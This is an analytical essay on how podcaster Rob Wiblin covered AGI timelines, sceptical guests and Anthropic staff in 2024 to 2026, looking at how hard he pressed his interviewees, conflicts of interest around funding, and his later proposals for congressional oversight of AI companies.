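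Wiblin and Ord differ more over whether people can stop dangerous research by coming to see it as wrong. Ord would like this to happen with AI whose reasoning humans can't read, as it has with human cloning. In his published highlights, Wiblin (2026) calls Ord "so idealistic" and says people in AI usually assume that everyone will follow their incentives. Ord answers that an economist would have struggled to predict that men would share the vote with women. Wiblin then takes Ord's side and complains that economists add a love of justice to their models only after they have failed to predict something. It's a good point, but he should have pressed his first objection further, because no company had to give up an enormous business when scientists decided not to clone people.

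### Changing his own forecast

The next day Wiblin recorded a new essay on the same subject, *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin 2026). In it, he says his previous essay might be the worst-timed thing he has ever published, because AI agents had become much more useful just as he was finishing it.

Wiblin goes through seven kinds of evidence and asks which surprised him. This is the right test, because impressive news shouldn't change your forecast if you were already expecting it. According to the research group METR, the length of the software tasks AI can complete had been doubling every four months. Wiblin was impressed, but he had expected that trend to continue. Five developments did make him expect AGI sooner, including useful agents arriving about a year early and the huge growth in AI companies' revenue.

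AI was still bad at running a business, which pointed the other way. An AI manager at a café in Stockholm had ordered 120 eggs when the café had no way to cook them. The café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. Wiblin said that if shops like this began to compete successfully with human managers, he would see it as a very big sign that AGI was close.

He also withdrew part of the argument he had built on Ord's work. In the earlier essay, he had said some AI agents might cost as much per hour as a software engineer. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, later found that AI's cost stayed at around 3% of what a person would cost for the same task, even as the tasks got longer. Wiblin told listeners he had been wrong about how much cost would hold AI back, but noted that the finding came from one analysis of one benchmark.

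Overall, he moved his forecast about a year earlier. He had considered fully automated AI research in 2028 "imaginable" and now considered it "plausible". He still thought it could take until the mid-2030s, partly because, as Ord argued, being a great programmer may not be enough.

In May, an OpenAI model disproved a widely believed conjecture about the unit distance problem, a famous puzzle in geometry. Wiblin found this impressive, but it didn't change his forecast because he already expected AI to become superhuman at mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. He said he would change his mind if models began to have sudden insights that nobody had had before, because companies don't train them directly to do that.

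Wiblin is less careful with critics he doesn't take seriously. His February essay ends with five reasons why the "radical pessimists" are wrong, meaning people in the media and universities who think AI is useless and the companies are nearly bankrupt. He names nobody who believes all of this, and says he wants to ask people who find AI useless "what the hell they are smoking". His evidence against them is strong. AI companies' annual revenue had risen almost fivefold to $30 billion, when even optimistic forecasters had expected $16 billion. But you can accept that AI is useful and sells well and still doubt that current methods will lead to AGI. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, would have been much harder to answer. He had argued on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that language models are a dead end, and Wiblin linked to that interview under his essay.

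### Are interviews a good way to test an argument?

Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, doubted the usual case for AI risk and got a long hearing in his episode. He and Lempel spent 158 minutes going through the arguments. He said afterwards that he no longer found the central argument of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* very compelling, although he still considered AI safety a high priority.

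One critic made 80 minutes of video in reply and complained that interviews are a poor format for this kind of criticism, because people find it hard to qualify every claim carefully while speaking, don't give exact references, and cover more arguments than anyone can reasonably answer. The critic also thought some of the arguments Garfinkel attacked weren't in the book. Lempel pointed out that the show notes linked to written versions of many of Garfinkel's arguments, but Lempel expected most listeners never to read them. He also agreed that he should have pressed Garfinkel on whether fairly narrow AI systems could become good at programming AI.

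The same problem affects Wiblin's interview with Ball. Wiblin summarises Ball's blog post from memory and can't remember when Ball wrote it. Ball was there to confirm the summary, but they also discuss the views of Yudkowsky, who was absent.

### The guests listeners asked for

In March 2025, when 80,000 Hours announced that it would concentrate on AGI, one listener asked whether the podcast would invite more people with well-reasoned doubts, suggesting among others the AI researchers Melanie Mitchell and François Chollet and the journalist Timothy B. Lee. The listener couldn't remember many guests who had argued against the team's basic view of AGI rather than its details, and couldn't remember those arguments getting much time or care. The listener argued that outsiders might therefore suspect the team didn't understand the objections, and that interviewing people from AI safety wouldn't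 help, because anyone who distrusted that community would distrust its guests too.

Yarrow Bouchard made a similar appeal that November, in the comments on Hutchinson's announcement. Bouchard praised Ord's 2025 episode for questioning what many people in effective altruism took for granted, and suggested Chollet, Sutton, Yann LeCun and Jeff Hawkins as guests. Bouchard argued that even if Wiblin were 95% sure they were wrong, he and his audience would have to work out why. Bouchard also warned that people who talk only to those who agree with them lose the ability to persuade anyone else. Another commenter thought the guests came from too narrow a group, and wanted to hear from more countries, faiths and walks of life.

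The complaint about time doesn't fit Ball or Ord, who each got well over two hours. But their episodes came out after March 2025, so the complaint may have been fair when the listener made it. The complaint about details is harder to dismiss, since Ball expects superintelligence within 20 years and Ord's median is 2038. Wiblin seems to know this. He told Ball that even opponents of superintelligence in their circle almost take for granted that someone will build it, and that people outside the circle don't share that assumption at all.

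He does discuss some of the people on these lists in their absence. Chollet created ARC-AGI, a reasoning test that Wiblin uses in his February essay to show how quickly AI is getting cheaper. OpenAI spent $4,500 a question to pass it, and about a year later could do as well for $11. Wiblin also reports there that LeCun now thinks AI that can replace a human worker is probably about ten years away. Listeners don't learn from these mentions what either researcher thinks current AI lacks. "Dismissing dissenting experts" is one of the 14 mistakes on Ord's list in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*.

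Wiblin responded to complaints in November 2025 by saying he needed more unexpected guests and points of view. Ball's interview came out three weeks later, but Hutchinson had listed it among the coming episodes before anyone complained. Wiblin had also already recorded his 2026 interview with Ajeya Cotra in October, according to 80,000 Hours. Shah is a better example of a different point of view, since Wiblin interviewed him two weeks after making the promise. Ord expressed real disagreement about dates in the summer, but it was his fifth appearance. These episodes are only part of what Wiblin released in 2026, so they don't show whether he kept his word over the whole year. A list of published episodes also doesn't show which sceptics he invited and which of them declined.

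## Is he too deferential to people who run AI companies?

Some people who share Wiblin's fears about AI think he is too easy on the companies building it. In an online argument about 80,000 Hours and those companies, one commenter was disappointed by how "soft-balled" some episodes had been. The commenter thought it might be better not to interview certain guests at all than to go easy on them, but didn't name an episode. Detailed criticism of any particular company interview is hard to find, so the best way to test the complaint is to read the transcripts.

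That commenter was mostly defending 80,000 Hours against a broader charge. A marketer had said that the organisation partners with AI companies by listing their jobs and promoting their staff. People know 80,000 Hours for trying to make the world better, so any company it recommends gains some of its good reputation. Job seekers, investors and customers may then assume that the company isn't doing anything terrible by trying to build AGI quickly.

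The commenter replied that 80,000 Hours also lists jobs at the United Nations and in several governments, and that nobody calls those partnerships. Someone else doubted that readers end up thinking better of the companies, since 80,000 Hours writes frankly about the harm the companies could do. A third person said that people who listen to detailed three-hour podcasts tend to weigh their options. The marketer answered that very few people do listen, and would be surprised if 1% of 80,000 Hours' audience had finished a three-hour episode with a company guest in the previous six months.

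Nobody in the argument had measured this. But if the marketer is right, it hardly matters how tough Wiblin is in the second hour, because most people only see that 80,000 Hours has given someone from Anthropic a platform.

One of the doubters later said that the marketer had been broadly right, and that recommending jobs at OpenAI was probably a worse mistake than they had realised. This person had no connection with 80,000 Hours and was conceding a point about job listings, not interviews. In September 2025 another critic objected that 80,000 Hours was still recommending Anthropic to talented engineers. Anthropic's founders had said they would put safety first, but several had worked on GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI, and the critic thought they had sped up the race both there and at Anthropic. The critic admitted this wasn't a balanced analysis.

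### Who the guests are

Most of the company guests discussed so far don't run a company. Rohin Shah and Jan Leike led safety teams, so if Wiblin is friendly to them, he is being friendly to people whose job is to worry about the same things he does.

Wiblin's interview with Mustafa Suleyman is a clearer test. Suleyman had cofounded DeepMind and was running a new AI company when he appeared on 80,000 Hours' *Mustafa Suleyman on getting Washington and Silicon Valley to tame AI* (2023). He was promoting a book that came out the same week. The episode lasts 59 minutes, and Wiblin told listeners that "we only got an hour with him". Wiblin usually prefers to wait for an author's other interviews before doing his own, but this time he hadn't.

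Suleyman was deeply worried about the future, yet his company planned to train a model with 10 to 100 times the computing power used for ChatGPT. An hour is a short time to discuss how those fit together and cover the rest of a book. Suleyman had the most power of these guests and got the least time, but we can't tell from one interview how Wiblin treats chief executives in general.

Nick Joseph and Holden Karnofsky are somewhere between leaders and ordinary employees of Anthropic. Joseph was head of training and managed more than 40 people, and Wiblin introduces him as one of the company's original cofounders. Karnofsky, who advises the company on preparing for the risks of advanced AI, has only the title "member of technical staff", but he is married to Anthropic's president.

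### Nick Joseph on Anthropic's promises

Wiblin interviewed Joseph on 30 May 2024 about responsible scaling policies, under which an AI company commits to adding safeguards as its models reach set levels of capability. Anthropic tests its models during training for early signs of danger, such as the ability to spread to an undefended computer. If a model shows them, Anthropic has to tighten its security and have experts try to get dangerous help out of the model before releasing it. If the company doesn't know how to make the model safe, it is supposed to stop.

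In the 80,000 Hours transcript, Wiblin's most persistent questions begin after about 52 minutes. He reads out some of the policy's vaguer wording, such as a promise to make theft of a model "unlikely", and asks who decides what it means. Joseph accepts the criticism and says a lot depends on people inside the company acting in good faith. Wiblin compares this to accounting, where the law doesn't let a big company audit its own books. Joseph says he would also feel more comfortable with outside auditors, but there aren't yet any that everyone trusts to do the work.

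Wiblin then asks what would stop Anthropic from dropping the policy. Joseph says the board has passed it, and that if somebody told him to ignore it and train a model, he and his team would refuse. Wiblin brings up OpenAI, whose nonprofit board was meant to keep the company focused on safety and was in effect overruled. He says he doesn't want to put all his trust in "interesting internal mechanisms". Joseph eventually agrees that company policies can't replace regulation.

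Wiblin is just as persistent about a promise he thinks Anthropic can't keep. Its policy suggested that the most capable models would need protection even from hackers working for a state like China, and nobody knows how to provide that. He expects Anthropic to face a choice between pausing for years and weakening the policy. Joseph says it should pause, work on security and make the case to governments. Wiblin asks what happens after months or years if the government doesn't help and other companies carry on. Joseph replies that any company can fail, and that the policy just adds another way to fail.

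That is a surprisingly strong commitment, and Wiblin could have asked whether Anthropic's leaders and investors would accept it. Instead he says, "It sounds like I'm having a go at you here," and tells Joseph he isn't to blame for the situation. They then agree that governments need to do more.

He gives up much sooner on the policy's escape clause. Wiblin has noticed that Anthropic could proceed with something it considers dangerous if a less careful competitor is getting too far ahead, and he asks whether this might defeat the policy's purpose. Joseph says it is a last resort, in case there is "some sort of AGI endgame race". Wiblin says OK and changes the subject without asking who would decide that the race had reached that point. Competition is the most likely reason for Anthropic to break its own rules, so this was probably the most important weak answer in the interview.

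Wiblin moves on from another difficult question before Joseph can answer it. He reads out a question from someone on Twitter, who asked why anyone should trust the policy when Anthropic hadn't kept earlier, less formal commitments not to advance AI capabilities. But he then asks about the formal process for withdrawing the policy. Joseph answers that instead, and never has to say whether Anthropic broke those commitments.

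Joseph also gets away with two easier evasions. Asked about making AI companies legally liable for the harm they cause, he says he isn't a lawyer and will skip the question, and Wiblin says, "OK, fair enough." Near the end, Wiblin admits he has given Joseph plenty of time to praise Anthropic and asks what is worst about it. Joseph answers that the stakes are so high. Wiblin could have pressed him for an actual fault, but instead asks whether the stakes make Anthropic a hard place for some people to work.

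But Wiblin does raise the argument that Joseph's job is harmful. Zvi Mowshowitz had told Wiblin earlier that year that people worried about AI shouldn't take jobs making the most powerful models better, and Wiblin points out that this arguably applies to training Claude. Joseph says that safety researchers need the best models to work on, and that Anthropic's own safety team wants the company to keep up with its rivals. Wiblin asks why Anthropic needs to train Claude 4 when researchers still have so much to learn from Claude 3. Joseph thinks safety work will be better targeted the closer we get to AGI. Wiblin also asks whether Anthropic makes the race worse by competing in it, and Joseph says he doubts the other companies would slow down if Anthropic disappeared.

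### Holden Karnofsky on trust and money

Wiblin recorded the 80,000 Hours interview *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* in July 2025. About 41 minutes in, he asks Karnofsky whether Anthropic's safety work so far is close to enough. Karnofsky says it is hard to tell because the work should become far more important as AI improves, but that the company could be on the right track. Wiblin doesn't ask what being off track would look like.

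He then says he feels "duped and burned" by OpenAI, which he thinks has lived up to perhaps 40% of its early promises, and asks whether Anthropic will go the same way. Karnofsky won't discuss OpenAI. He says anyone who trusts an AI company because of one pledge or an unusual board is setting themselves up for disappointment, and that they should either look at everything the company has done or not trust any AI company.

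This is candid, and Wiblin sees the problem with it, which is that Anthropic must have to persuade the people it hires to trust it. Karnofsky says he would take a recruit through a list of 20 things Anthropic has done more responsibly than its competitors. Wiblin doesn't ask him to name any of them. He had already heard a good deal about Anthropic's safety research, but listeners would have learned more from hearing about a few decisions that had cost the company money.

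A few minutes later Wiblin says, "Maybe I'm really weakening off on the hardball questions here," and suggests that Anthropic is better managed than its rivals. He asks whether Karnofsky has anything positive or negative to say about that. Karnofsky says that whoever manages the company is doing a great job, and that this person is his wife. The exchange is a good example of the softness the commenter complained about.

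Wiblin is tougher on Karnofsky's view of the race. Karnofsky says that most AI companies don't want to slow down, so Anthropic would achieve little by dropping out. Wiblin asks whether the others might take fewer risks with one less competitor, and then whether their leaders could be more frightened than they admit in public. Karnofsky says he has a fair idea of what the big players say in private, and that he will look foolish if they all secretly want to slow down.

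They also return to responsible scaling policies, which Karnofsky helped to invent. He says he never meant them as promises to pause whatever anyone else did, which is why the original proposal included an escape clause. He now thinks some companies have made commitments they wouldn't keep, and that it would probably be wrong for Anthropic to give up its place at the front while others went ahead. Wiblin recalls pressing Joseph on this a year earlier, and says it is understandable that Joseph didn't say Anthropic would just ignore its policy. In fact, Joseph had said Anthropic should pause. Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, was disagreeing with a colleague about the company's central safety promise, and Wiblin could have asked him which of them was right about what the company would do.

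Karnofsky adds that he is moving towards vaguer commitments because, although they "sound worse", they still put pressure on a company. Wiblin had made vague wording one of his main complaints to Joseph, but with Karnofsky he moves on to ask which kinds of AI safety work are overrated.

Wiblin asks Karnofsky directly about money 3 hours 43 minutes into the interview. He says Karnofsky's family has a stake in Anthropic worth tens of millions of dollars, possibly hundreds of millions, and that even someone "very pure of heart" might struggle to think clearly with that much to gain. Karnofsky calls this a totally legitimate concern. He says he has never cared much about money but doesn't expect anyone to believe him, and that people should judge his arguments for themselves.

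Wiblin objects that outsiders don't have the information to do that. This is a good reply, but he then suggests that staying on guard may be healthy for everyone, and the conversation moves to how hard it is to form opinions about anything. He never asks what Karnofsky does about the conflict, for example whether the family plans to give the shares away or whether Karnofsky stays out of any decisions.

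Just before this, Wiblin had asked whether Anthropic should push harder for strong regulation. Karnofsky said he mostly wanted to abstain because he wasn't on the policy team. Wiblin then offered him a reason for caution, that a policy might look naive in a few years, and Karnofsky agreed that policy is complex.

Across the two interviews, Wiblin raises nearly every serious objection to Anthropic, often in a stronger form than its critics do. He is less good at pressing guests when their answers don't address the objection. Guests can cut passages before publication, so the original recordings may have included some of the missing follow-ups.

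### What a friendly manner gets him

Company staff don't have to talk to Wiblin, and it is hard to know how many would refuse a more hostile interviewer. But Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, scores humanity's handling of AI at close to 0 out of 10 and says he isn't sure the company will still be among the leaders in a few years. Few people would say that about their employer to an interviewer they expected to use it against them.

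Wiblin's manner also helps him get technical detail from guests. Mowshowitz had criticised Anthropic for leaving too small a safety margin between one round of tests and the point at which a model might be dangerous. Joseph can't give the sizes of the jumps between models because they are confidential, but he says the improvement from Claude 2 to Claude 3 was bigger than the margin. Wiblin asks how Anthropic would find out that the margin was too small. Joseph says the clearest sign would be a new model that shot past the warning stage and was probably already dangerous. An outsider can use that to argue for a wider margin, and would get less from a defensive guest.

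The disadvantage is that Wiblin sometimes helps the guest out. When he asks Joseph to estimate the risk that someone steals a model, Joseph worries that people would take the number too seriously. "I slightly want to push you on this," Wiblin says, and argues that governments deserve to know if Anthropic privately thinks the risk is 1% to 3% a year. Joseph says nobody could verify such a figure. Wiblin then argues against the idea himself, saying that a dishonest company could always claim to be under the limit. This is intellectually honest, but it leaves Joseph with little to defend.

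The concern is harder to ignore because Wiblin's employer, 80,000 Hours, encourages people to take jobs at AI companies, and so has a reason to hope that those jobs do good. Joseph spends more than 20 minutes of the interview on careers, including what Anthropic is hiring for. He also says that 80,000 Hours contacted him years earlier and persuaded him to start working on safety sooner. Wiblin hadn't realised it had influenced Joseph so much, and says he doesn't know whether it helped. To his credit, Wiblin finishes by sending listeners to an 80,000 Hours article on whether anyone should work at a leading AI company, which he calls a "pretty vexed question".

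### Who pays for the show

Karnofsky also cofounded and used to run the show's largest funder, Coefficient Giving, when it was called Open Philanthropy. When he came on in 2023, 80,000 Hours disclosed this in the episode description, along with his wife's position at Anthropic. In 2025 the description mentioned his wife's role, his financial stake and his past at Open Philanthropy, but not that the foundation funds much of 80,000 Hours' work. He had left the foundation by then, so the conflict was smaller, but disclosing the funding would have taken only one sentence.

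A funder can influence a show without asking for anything, so it matters whether the show publishes criticism of Coefficient Giving. On 5 November 2026 the show released an interview from another podcast, *NonZero*, because Wiblin thought his listeners might be interested. The guest was Jeremie Harris, who runs Gladstone AI and coauthored a 2024 report on AI risk for the State Department. According to 80,000 Hours, Harris claims that Open Philanthropy discouraged people from briefing officials in Washington because it feared the officials would respond with a Manhattan Project for superintelligence. He also says its grantees learned to tell it what it wanted to hear.

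This time the description discloses the funding. It also warns that not everyone will remember the history as Harris does, and notes that he thinks the foundation got the problem "much more right than almost anyone". Publishing this is a real sign of independence. But Wiblin wasn't the interviewer, so we can't infer from it how hard he would press someone from the foundation.

### Defending Anthropic, and inspecting it

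Wiblin's essays are a better guide to his own opinion of the companies than his interviews, because he has no guest to be polite to. In *Are Anthropic and its supporters hypocritical, naive, and anti-democratic?*, Wiblin (2026) sides with Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon. The company's contract ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and letting AI alone decide to kill people. When Anthropic refused to drop these conditions, Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, declared it a "supply chain risk", which threatened its ability to do much business in the United States.

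Critics said people like Wiblin had always wanted the government to control AI and were now complaining that it did. Wiblin answers that you can support a fire chief's power to close streets for safety and still object if the chief starts charging bribes to use them. Unlike in his February essay on people who think AI is useless, he names his main opponents and gives their reasons. He concedes to Palmer Luckey, who founded the military contractor Anduril, that it is simplest for an army if its suppliers have no say in its operations. Wiblin thinks this could be a reasonable argument for ending the contract, but not for trying to destroy the company.

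His case is convincing, and Anthropic's competitors OpenAI and Microsoft also took its side. But Wiblin doesn't criticize Anthropic anywhere in the essay. He doesn't ask whether a company so worried about AI should have been selling it to the military at all, which some of Anthropic's critics in AI safety would consider the more important question.

By 6 November 2026, when he recorded his essay on Congress, Wiblin was proposing much tighter control of all the AI companies, including Anthropic. He wants hearings at which company staff have to answer under oath. 80,000 Hours lists some of his questions, such as what Anthropic's safety case is and "Which safety results were too embarrassing to publish?" He would also put government auditors inside the companies, protect whistleblowers, and bar companies from using a new model internally until it is at least six months old. That last rule is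 meant to slow down AI that improves itself, and it would be expensive for any company that relies on its newest model to do research.

These proposals are consistent with his defence of Anthropic in the spring, since he also wants companies to be able to get clearly political decisions overturned quickly in court. They are a tougher version of what he told Joseph in 2024. Joseph objected then that there were no established auditors, but that objection has become weaker. By November 2026 the research group METR had spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic studying how much its AI was speeding up its own development, although Anthropic redacted much of the report. Joseph could skip a question about liability and Karnofsky could decline to talk about OpenAI, but under Wiblin's plan their colleagues would find it much harder to avoid such questions in front of Congress.
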